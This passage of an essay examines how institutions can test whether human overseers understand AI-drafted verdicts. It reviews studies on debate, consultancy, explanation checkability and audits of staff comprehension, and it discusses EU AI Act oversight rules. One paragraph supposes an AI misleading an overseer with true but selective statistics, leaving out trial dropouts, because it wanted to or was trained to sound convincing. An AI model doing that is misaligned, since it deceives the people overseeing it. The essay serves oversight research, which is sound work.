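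Models can also reject their own correct answers. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and then grade the answers in a separate session. To catch a model that approved everything, they also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers. In 31% of cases, the grade contradicted the model's own earlier work. One model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. A model's answer and its grade can agree and both be wrong, so the true error rate could be higher.

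An institution can still have the AI do the laborious work, such as drafting fifty variants of a trial, while staff or ordinary software apply the approval rule to work out each verdict. Flaws are harder to get this way because the AI can't plant an error it doesn't recognise as one. The institution would need people or a different AI to supply those errors.

### What if the AI is always there?

All of this may seem irrelevant if Paul will work with an AI every day. Few people would test an accountant without a calculator, and an institution that cares about good verdicts should want to know how overseers perform with the tools they use.

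For some skills that is a good argument. Marta doesn't need to divide 60 by 120 in her head. But a calculator doesn't draft the accounts, and an AI that drafts verdicts has to give good advice about the drafts it got wrong. Say it gets 50 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and Paul asks it to check each one. If it overlooked its own mistakes as often as the models in the invented-physics experiment did, about 37 bad verdicts would get through. A different AI that caught 71% of errors, as GPT-5.5 did in Litvak's papers, would let through about 15. Neither rate comes from drug verdicts, and the second is probably too optimistic, since other AIs may overlook the same errors the first one makes.

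The argument also assumes that the AI is honest, which includes not misleading Paul with true statements. If he asks how the drug did, the AI could truthfully answer that 60% of the patients who finished recovered, compared with 45% of the controls. Paul would have to understand dropouts already to ask what happened to the twenty patients who didn't finish. An AI could therefore mislead him without lying, either because it wanted to or because its training had rewarded it for sounding convincing.

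Finally, the AI may be unavailable when the overseer most needs it. If the regulator discovers that one version of its AI has been leaving out dropouts, it will probably withdraw that version, and someone must then review every verdict it drafted. Paul can't ask the withdrawn AI which of his approvals were wrong, and if he asked its replacement, he couldn't tell whether the replacement counts patients correctly either. An overseer can safely leave the division to a machine, but he needs to know without help which patients to count and why, so that is what he should be tested on without an AI.

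## Do the tests agree with one another and predict better oversight?

An institution that doubts any single test could require two, to catch people whom one test alone would let through. This fails if people can pass both with the same shortcut. Four hypothetical overseers of the drug trial show which pairs of tests have this weakness.

The reciter has memorised the AI's explanation of the verdict. The gambler has noticed that changing a fact rarely changes a verdict. The proofreader spots odd numbers and awkward wording but knows little about trials. The expert understands trials and works out every verdict from the file, but never reads the AI's argument.

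Suppose the institution uses a crude version of each test. The explain-back has no follow-up questions. The perturbation test asks what the verdict should be, and eight of its ten changes leave the verdict unchanged. The planted flaws are in verdicts the overseers haven't seen, but the flaws read awkwardly. The reconstruction uses the drug trial that everyone has already studied.

| | Explain-back | Perturbation | Planted flaw | Reconstruction |
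|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciter | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Gambler | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Proofreader | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Expert | Passes | Passes | Catches only flaws that change the verdict | Passes |

The reciter passes both the explain-back and the reconstruction from memory, so combining those two tests gives no extra protection against her. The reciter, the gambler and the proofreader each fail at least one test in every one of the other five pairs.

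If the expert's signature means she vouches for the AI's reasons as well as its verdict, she is passing tests she should fail, and only a flaw planted in the reasoning behind a correct verdict will reveal this. That leaves three pairs of tests that deal with all four overseers, and each pair includes planted flaws.

But real people can combine shortcuts. A reciter who learns to proofread passes three of the crude tests, and if she also hears that verdicts rarely change, she passes all four. So removing a shortcut helps more than adding a test. Balancing the variants stops the gambler, using a new trial stops the reciter from rebuilding the argument from memory, and rewording sentences in the sound verdicts stops the proofreader.

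A second test helps less if the same overseers pass both without understanding the verdict. Suppose 20% of the overseers who don't understand it pass each test. If passing one test doesn't make passing the other more likely, only 4% pass both. If a colleague has taught the same people shortcuts for both tests, 20% pass both. Two tests may therefore agree because both measure understanding or because both can be passed through coaching. To find out which, an institution needs to compare the results with something outside the tests, and the obvious choice is how well people judge real verdicts.

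### Where the measures part ways

Experiments from before the spread of chatbots gave reason to doubt that one kind of score can stand in for another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The models all behaved alike but used different numbers of facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the model's formula, while others saw only its answers. Participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

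People who saw the formula of a model with few inputs were better at guessing its predictions. But people who saw a model's formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. A perturbation test of how well people predict the AI's answer could therefore have favoured the display that made them worse at catching errors.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Participants worked with an AI that judged the fat content of meals. In one online experiment they predicted the AI's decision from its explanation, and in another they made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Results from the first task didn't predict results from the second. How much people trusted or liked the explanations didn't predict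 how well they decided either.

Both teams compared groups of people who saw different explanations, but an institution also needs to know whether people who predict better than others in their group also catch more errors. Suppose that showing the formula raises everyone's prediction score by ten points and lowers everyone's error-catching score by ten. Among people who saw the same explanation, the best predictors could still be the best at catching errors. The experiments are good evidence against using prediction scores to choose an explanation, but weaker evidence against using them to choose an overseer.

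Newer work with AI agents has found a gap between how careful people feel and how careful they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made a mistake that the automatic checks caught, and sometimes made one that they missed. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, on-screen actions, heart signals and self-ratings.

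Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they often missed silent ones and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, and some found such evidence and misread it. An institution that measured confidence or activity would have rated all of them too highly. In interviews beforehand, people had described prompting an agent and approving its actions while caring only whether the result worked. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that no single behaviour separated good oversight from bad. For example, a short prompt could come from someone who wasn't thinking or someone who knew exactly what to ask for.

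### What oversight experiments record

Researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves mostly score whether the person reaches the right answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They answered each one, questioned a chatbot, and then answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. When asked beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

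Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot. They would have averaged 75% by copying its answers. The half who had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers did better than the others on the questions it got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the chatbot's first answer was wrong, along with the participants' notes on their reasoning. In 20 cases the chatbot had changed its answer and argued for the right one. Four people seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one had consulted an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. So only a little over half of the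 72 conversations showed something like understanding.

Participants also took four short reasoning tests, which give a hint of whether any such test predicts good oversight. Accuracy on the main task had a correlation of 0.25 with scores for handling numbers and 0.15 with scores for logical deduction. The other two tests showed no clear relationship with accuracy, and none of the scores helped to predict it in the fuller statistical models. With only four questions per person, however, the experiment could easily have missed a test that does predict good oversight.

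In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The half who also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4, scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Ten other people who worked without any AI also scored 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers.

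Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. In the drug trial, Paul might confirm that 60 patients recovered and that 60 out of 100 is 60%, and then become more confident that the regulator should approve the drug.

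The people who saw GPT-4's answers also had very similar scores. In the group that saw the answers without the list, the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically fall from the average, was 4 points, or about two questions in 48. It was 12 points for the ten people without AI. When nearly everyone scores close to the AI, there is little variation for a test of understanding to predict.

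Recchia and colleagues paid the first 67 participants extra for short written summaries of their reasoning and required summaries from the other 39. Participants also recorded their screens as they worked. The main results, however, concern participants' answers and how probable they thought those answers were. The researchers also trained a language model on the research of the two best performers, but this did not improve its judgment of answers.

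*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that gave human judges a different kind of help. The paper analyses the decisions of 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. Others took part in a consultancy, in which a single copy argued for one statement and answered their questions. Everyone chose again afterwards.

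| | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above chance, and no experts had checked the statements. After a debate, more confident judges were more often right. Of the judges who had read one, including some who then discussed it in groups, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Consultancy raised judges' confidence more than debate did but didn't improve their accuracy.

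Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges, most of which were weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues asked individual judges for a choice and a confidence rating, but not for their reasons. One condition still comes close to a perturbation test. In it, 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58% of the time, which wasn't reliably better than guessing, so it isn't clear that they had learned anything they could apply beyond the claim they read about.

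In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at how judges reached their verdicts, but all of their judges were AI systems. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each answer was right. In some rounds the judge also read a critic's opinion, which improved the judge's labelling in three of the five pairs of models.

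They also coded whether each judge had worked through the problem or merely summarised what others had said. Where the critic helped, judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts in debates. In the two other pairs, judges checked less once a critic joined. In one of those pairs, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, depending on the format.

This is the closest thing to evidence that how a judge reasons predicts whether extra help will improve its verdicts, but it has two weaknesses. In the pairs where checking collapsed, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so we can't tell from five pairs which condition mattered. Those judges' overall scores also stayed about the same when they checked less.

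### When an explanation can be checked

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments in which an AI recommended a decision and a person made it, to find out when the two together did better than either alone. In their view, an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the person check whether the recommendation is right, and many explanations fail to improve decisions because they don't allow this. They think it matters much less, for a single decision, whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer.

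Their main example is a maze. The AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze or take the AI's word. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. This check can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, because a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

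Checking also becomes harder if the AI has to say which of three exits is closest and draws the path to only one of them. The person can see that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation wouldn't help, whereas showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would.

Most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld reviewed showed which factors had influenced the AI. In the drug trial, such an explanation might show that dropouts weighed heavily in the verdict. It would be true but wouldn't help Paul decide whether the verdict was right. A list of all 120 patients and their outcomes would let him recount the recoveries, but he would still need to know that the rule covers everyone assigned. Fok and Weld accept that people can check an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like.

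If they are right, the ability to check an argument should matter more for good verdicts than the ability to predict the AI. That favours testing with planted flaws over perturbation questions about what the AI would say. It also means an overseer's score may depend as much on the explanations as on her own ability. Marta might catch most flaws in verdicts that come with a patient list, but far fewer in verdicts that only name the important factors.

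Fok and Weld's account has weak points. They classified the explanations as checkable or not when the results were already known, which makes a good fit easier to find. One of their successes may also have another explanation. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people questioning a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. People may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the chatbot, which would raise the team's score without anyone checking an argument. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, freelancers could look up GPT-4's claims, but their research made them more confident in its wrong answers. Being able to check claims isn't enough if people stop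 after confirming the parts that are correct.

### The study that would settle it

To find out whether the tests predict better oversight, researchers could give the same overseers all four tests and then have them judge real AI-prepared verdicts whose errors the researchers know. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Each experiment described here made only one or two of the necessary measurements, usually in different people.

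The study needs people with a wide range of ability, perhaps 200 reviewers and trainees. They would take the four tests in different orders, on trials they hadn't seen, along with an ordinary exam on clinical trials. Some weeks later they would judge a large batch of verdicts with the AI's text in front of them, as they would at work. A test of understanding is worth using only if it predicts their performance on this batch better than the exam does. Another group would judge the same batch without taking the tests, because explaining and rebuilding arguments might itself make people better overseers.

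The errors must be the AI's own, and finding them takes a lot of work. If the AI gets one verdict in twenty wrong, a separate team would have to rework about 800 cases to find 40 errors. The team should also judge each verdict by what the file could have shown at the time. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications, only one of which ends in default. If the AI made the same decision on both, marking it right for one and wrong for the other would measure luck.

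So many errors are necessary because a short record hides real differences between people. The correlation that a study finds between a test and the verdicts is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the verdict record)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose that overseers catch 60% of the AI's errors on average, that their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, that the test has a reliability of 0.8, and that the true correlation is 0.6.

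| AI errors that each overseer judges | Reliability of the verdict record | Correlation the study would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The top row matches Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, in which the chatbot's original answer was wrong on one question per person. An overseer would meet five errors in 100 ordinary verdicts. With 40 errors and 200 people, a result of 0.48 would be accurate to within about 0.1. That would be enough to show that a test predicts something, but not to rank two tests that do about equally well.

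In a batch of 200 verdicts with 40 errors, errors would be four times as common as they are at work. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the batch would probably understate how many overseers miss on the job. It could still show who catches more, but a smaller group should judge verdicts at the normal error rate to measure how much everyone misses. The researchers should also count false alarms and compare each overseer's final decisions with the AI's drafts, because an overseer who catches 20 errors but overturns 30 sound verdicts has made the results worse.

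Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the tests would keep working once people's jobs depended on them. The researchers could find out by coaching a randomly chosen half of the overseers for the tests. If coaching raised their scores but not the number of AI errors they caught, that would show that people can improve on the tests without getting better at oversight.

At ten minutes a verdict, 200 people judging 200 verdicts each would need nearly 6,700 hours, about four times as much work as Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, which cost roughly $89,000 in basic payments. It would be cheaper to start with the records from that experiment. Examiners who didn't know the right answers could mark each person's written reasons on half of the questions, and the researchers could check whether the marks predicted accuracy on the other half, especially where GPT-4 was wrong. This would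 need no new overseers, but it would test only something like explain-back, with about six AI errors per person in each half.

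## Can an institution make passing a condition of approval?

An institution could refuse to let a verdict take effect until the overseer has passed a test. It would have to decide whom to examine, how often, and what happens to the verdict when somebody fails. The most detailed proposal so far is Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit, which no company has tried. They designed it for companies that use AI to do AI research, and it turns Lin and colleagues' idea of a minimum level of understanding into an examination with penalties.

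### How a comprehension audit would work

The audit covers a "contribution", a unit of work for which a person or team is accountable, such as a change to how a company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes, most of them written by AI. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

Auditors with specialist expertise choose a contribution and study its code, records and results without telling the people responsible. They announce the audit only after this, and hold the meeting too soon afterwards for anyone to fill gaps in their knowledge. The team's managers propose who should attend, but the auditors can insist on anyone who did a material part of the work.

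The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must disclose when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors grade what contributors understood when they approved it. The auditors ask open questions, repeat the answers back to check them, and follow up when an answer sounds rehearsed. They make allowances for nerves, disabilities and people speaking a second language.

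The depth of understanding they expect depends on the subject:

| Tier | What contributors must show | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Thorough knowledge | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Good familiarity and proper care | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | No more than the field as a whole understands | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour |

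The bottom tier addresses the complaint that nobody can explain why a modern AI system does what it does. Marta, likewise, wouldn't have to explain what happened inside the AI as it drafted the drug verdict. But a regulator would need to move the analysis of results up a tier, because that analysis makes up almost all of a drug verdict.

The auditors then give one of three grades. A pass means somebody showed at least the minimum understanding of every aspect they examined. A conditional pass means the team fell short in a less important area and has a deadline to fix it. A single critical gap can lead to a failure, and the company must then stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw what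 it has already released. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as if it had failed.

The team or its managers can appeal to a review board. The restrictions stay in force while the board decides. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built a program that tries many ways of adjusting a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that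 broke down halfway could beat runs that finished. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

In the second case, an engineer got an odd test result, reran the test and reported only the normal second result. The engineer can list three possible causes and explain the decision not to investigate them, but can't justify leaving out the first result. The team passes with recommendations, because the audit doesn't fail people for errors of scientific judgement that they can reason about when asked.

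A regulator couldn't adopt that last rule unchanged. Suppose an overseer excludes the twenty participants who quit the drug trial, approves the drug, and under questioning discusses the choice intelligently but can't defend it. He may understand the argument well enough to pass, but the drug still fails the approval rule. The regulator would have to block the verdict as well as grade the overseer.

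### What a sample can show

Auditors can't examine everything, so they take a sample. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. Each randomly chosen contribution then has a chance of 1 − f of passing, and the chance that at least one of n audits finds a failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, the chance that 17 audits all come out clean is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, so the auditors have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for other cases:

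| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. Suppose a quarter of a company's teams understand nothing they approve and the other teams understand everything. If the auditors use all 17 audits on one randomly chosen team, their chance of finding a failure is 25%, because every audit of that team will have the same result. Spreading the audits across teams avoids this.

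The formula also assumes that an audit never passes a team that should fail. If auditors recognise only half of the failures, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 5%, and they need 90 audits instead of 44 for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

A clean record is weaker evidence than the 99% might suggest. If one contribution in ten would fail, 17 audits still have about a 17% chance of finding nothing. Bodkin and colleagues say that when failures are that rare, auditors should also look for warning signs, such as a team that produces much more code with less review. These targeted audits will find more failures, but auditors can't use the results to estimate the company-wide failure rate, so they should report them separately from the random audits.

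Repeated audits also produce false fails. If Marta has a 5% chance of wrongly failing any one audit, she has a 58% chance of wrongly failing at least one of 17. An institution that suspended overseers after one failure would lose many of its best ones. It makes more sense to hold only the verdict in question, hear an appeal, and suspend an overseer only for a pattern of failures.

A real failure also casts doubt on the overseer's other verdicts, most of which the institution hasn't examined. If Paul can't explain one rejection, he may not have understood the others he signed that month either. The regulator would have to reopen some of them, including any that have already taken effect.

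### Fewer comments on more code

To show that such audits are needed, Bodkin and colleagues counted how much people comment on one another's code. Programmers reviewing a colleague's change can attach comments to particular lines. The study covered 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first three months of 2024, before AI agents were writing much code, with October 2025 to June 2026.

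In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on changes with no trace of AI and 1.44 on changes that showed signs of it, while the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. The share of changes that got any human review stayed close to 80% for those with no trace of AI and was usually lower for the rest. The share fell furthest, from about half to 20%, for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk. In projects active throughout the period, though, about 44% of those accounts' changes were still reviewed in June 2026.

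Comments per line fell partly because the changes got larger. By the study's figures, the average reviewed change without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Comments per line on these changes fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.10 in June 2026. Changes with signs of AI got as many comments each as the others. Reviewers do seem to be spreading their attention more thinly, but less so than the per-line figures suggest.

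The count also can't identify all AI-written code, because some popular tools leave no trace. The changes without signs of AI probably include many that AI wrote, which may be why comments fell in both groups.

Comments are only a proxy for understanding. A reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to say about it, or comment on its spelling without understanding it. The comments also come from reviewers, whereas the audit would examine the people who submitted the work. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a fall in comments doesn't prove poor understanding and that a steady figure doesn't prove good understanding. They suggest using such figures to choose what to audit, and later checking the figures against the audit results.

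### Cheating, weak auditors and blame

People will cram for any examination that can stop their work. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and a promise that nobody will suffer personally for failing. Short notice should work well for a contribution with hundreds of code changes, which nobody can learn in two days, but it would work badly for the drug verdict, because Paul could learn its half-page argument over lunch. A regulator should question him without warning before the verdict takes effect, or ask him to assess a new trial that needs the same reasoning.

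Warning overseers that they might be audited could also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. If overseers respond the same way, most of the benefit could come from extra checking of verdicts that nobody audits.

An audit can also be superficial. The auditors may know too little, see too little of the work, or accept fluent answers. The proposal calls for expert auditors who spend months inside the company, and it lets them use AI to prepare as long as they can justify their grades from their own understanding. It's unclear whether that would be enough, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues recommend wouldn't fully answer the question. They want two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time, but the auditors could agree because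 both were misled by the same confident explanation. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit didn't work.

Auditors may prefer not to find failures. Internal auditors answer to managers who want the release to go ahead, and external ones may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues would have a review board oversee the auditors, and they regard mandatory external audits by an auditor the company cannot choose as a strong safeguard. Few organisations are currently qualified to audit, few companies hire them, and participation is mostly voluntary, so auditors have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies they audit.

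The opposite danger is that audits make scapegoats of the staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. The audit's rules forbid using a failure in discipline or performance reviews, assign the repair to an executive, and hold the team responsible as a group. These protections look weaker in practice, because if Marta's failure delays a product by a month, her colleagues will know whose answers caused it, even if her performance review doesn't mention it. The rules would protect her better if the institution also gave her enough time to understand what she signs. If it doesn't, whoever set the pace is at fault.

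Competition could weaken the scheme. A company that pauses a release while its rivals don't has good reason to ask for a lower pass mark next time. Bodkin and colleagues answer that losing track of one's own research is also bad for business, and that companies have begun to accept outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting independent evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues think only rules that bind all competitors would hold up against this pressure, and they favour making the audits a legal requirement once a pilot has succeeded.

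### What examining people costs

The proposed pilot would have two full-time auditors do 22 audits over three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that this would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving auditors access and training. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit. At that rate, 17 audits a quarter would take about 770 hours, and 90 would take about 4,100 hours, or the work of eight full-time experts.

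The number of audits needed depends on the failure rate, not the amount of work. If AI tripled a company's output and the failure rate stayed at 25%, 17 random audits would still have a 99% chance of finding a failure. But the share of work audited would fall by two-thirds, so about three times as many failures would go ahead unexamined. Each contribution would probably also be larger and take longer to prepare for.

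The staff also need time to understand their work, and the time they need does grow with output. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck once AI writes code faster than people can check it. A company that took the audits seriously would have to slow down to a pace its people can follow, or find quicker ways for them to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues would welcome slowing down, since they describe the audit as a brake.

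Suppose an examiner at a drug regulator needs two hours to work through a case and question its overseer. Examining all 250 verdicts in a quarter would take 500 hours, or one full-time examiner, so the regulator could make passing a condition of every approval. But if an expert could decide the case from scratch in two hours, the AI would no longer save any expert time. Examining every verdict makes sense where a mistake would be very serious, or where testing an overseer is much quicker than redoing the work.

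### What the law asks of overseers

The best-known legal rule on overseers' understanding is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It says that a high-risk system must reach the organisation using it in such a way that the overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
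- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Because the article uses the word "enabled", Paul may be able to understand the output of the drug regulator's AI in the sense the article requires if its maker supplies a manual explaining that the system counts everyone assigned to each group, even if he never opens the manual. The article is also more about understanding the system than understanding the case. Article 26 of the Act applies to the organisation that uses the system. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), that organisation must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Neither article, as described there, requires an overseer to pass a test. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such rules more broadly for listing what overseers must be able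 to do without saying much about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates come from an amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which attributes part of the burden on companies to late technical standards. The law also softens a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

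Official guidance doesn't yet fill the gap. The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft covers only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on meeting the obligations will follow. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by having a person sign everything.

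A European standard on human oversight is also being drafted. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026. The table of contents has headings on training material and on testing for automation bias, but none on testing whether overseers understand what they approve. It also has a heading on reviewers' competency for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features.

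Regulators will still need a way to decide whether oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of methods, from checklists at one end to experiments at the other. A checklist covers items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether a stop button exists. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

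The checklist is easy to use, but oversight that doesn't work can pass it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes one for hiring systems that asks whether overseers have received documentation or training on how the system functions. Paul could have sat through the training and learned nothing. Experiments would reveal this, but they need specialists, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance whether to do so after each update to the AI or change of staff. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

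They suggest combining the two, perhaps by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result and be wrong, as it would for Paul. An institution would do better to also test a random sample of the overseers who satisfy the checklist.

### Licensing the overseer

Some professions examine people in advance instead of examining each decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators only after a written examination and an operating test. In the simulator part of the test, examiners introduce equipment failures and watch how the candidate responds, much as a tester plants flaws in verdicts. The licence covers a particular plant, and operators must pass further tests to keep it, including an operating test every year. In the United States, would-be pilots take a written test and then a practical one, in which the examiner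 questions them on the ground and watches them fly.

Licensing overseers would let one examination cover a year's verdicts. It would suit the drug regulator better than an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues point out that nuclear operators and similar professionals are responsible for engineered systems whose principles are well understood, whereas nobody fully understands modern AI. But the principles of drug trials are well understood, so an examiner can write questions about dropouts and know the answers. The regulator could follow the nuclear rule by tying each licence to a particular version of the AI and retesting overseers when the version changes, at least on the errors the new version tends to make.

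A licence can't show that Marta read a particular verdict. She might pass every examination and then sign forty drafts unread at the end of a long week. Random audits of signed verdicts would catch that, and testers could also add disguised cases to her work, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts. The audits would take less time with licensed overseers, because examiners could skip the basics of trials and ask only about the case.

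### Can a team pass together?

In a comprehension audit, at least one member of the team must be able to answer each important question. No one person has to understand the whole contribution, which Bodkin and colleagues think would be unreasonable to expect in research, where large groups work together. If the person who knew some part has left the company, those who continue to build on it must relearn it, within about two months for important systems.

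Oversight is often divided in a similar way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes one arrangement where an operator watches single outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that the operators and developers are talking to each other. The compliance officer's check matters because a team can know every part of an argument and still get the conclusion wrong.

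Suppose three people share responsibility for the drug verdict, and an auditor questions each about their own part. All three answer correctly. The lawyer says the approval rule covers everyone assigned to the drug. The data manager says the results table lists the 100 patients who finished. The statistician says 60 out of 100 is 60%, which is 15 points better than the controls. Yet together they have approved a drug that should fail, because the table leaves out patients the rule covers and nobody was responsible for comparing the two.

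The team in Bodkin and colleagues' first invented case had much the same problem. Its leader knew what the program should do with runs that stopped early, and the code showed what it actually did, but nobody compared the two until an auditor asked.

An auditor can test for this with questions that connect one person's part to another's, such as "Are the 100 patients in this table the ones the rule covers?" The team can work out the answer together, as long as they do it in the meeting without help. It would be safer still to require one person who can explain the whole main argument and knows whom to ask about each part. That person needn't know how to write the code or run the trial. For a verdict as short as the drug trial's, the person who signs it should meet this requirement, because one person can understand the whole argument and a colleague's understanding doesn't help Paul notice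 what is wrong.

Institutions can also have several people repeat a check instead of dividing it up. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 bars any action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If two reviewers each check half of an argument and catch 80% of the errors in their half, they miss 20% of the errors. If each checks the whole argument, still catches 80% of the errors, and misses errors independently of the other, together they miss only 4%. In practice they will miss more than 4%, because they tend to miss the same errors. The institution also pays for the whole check twice.
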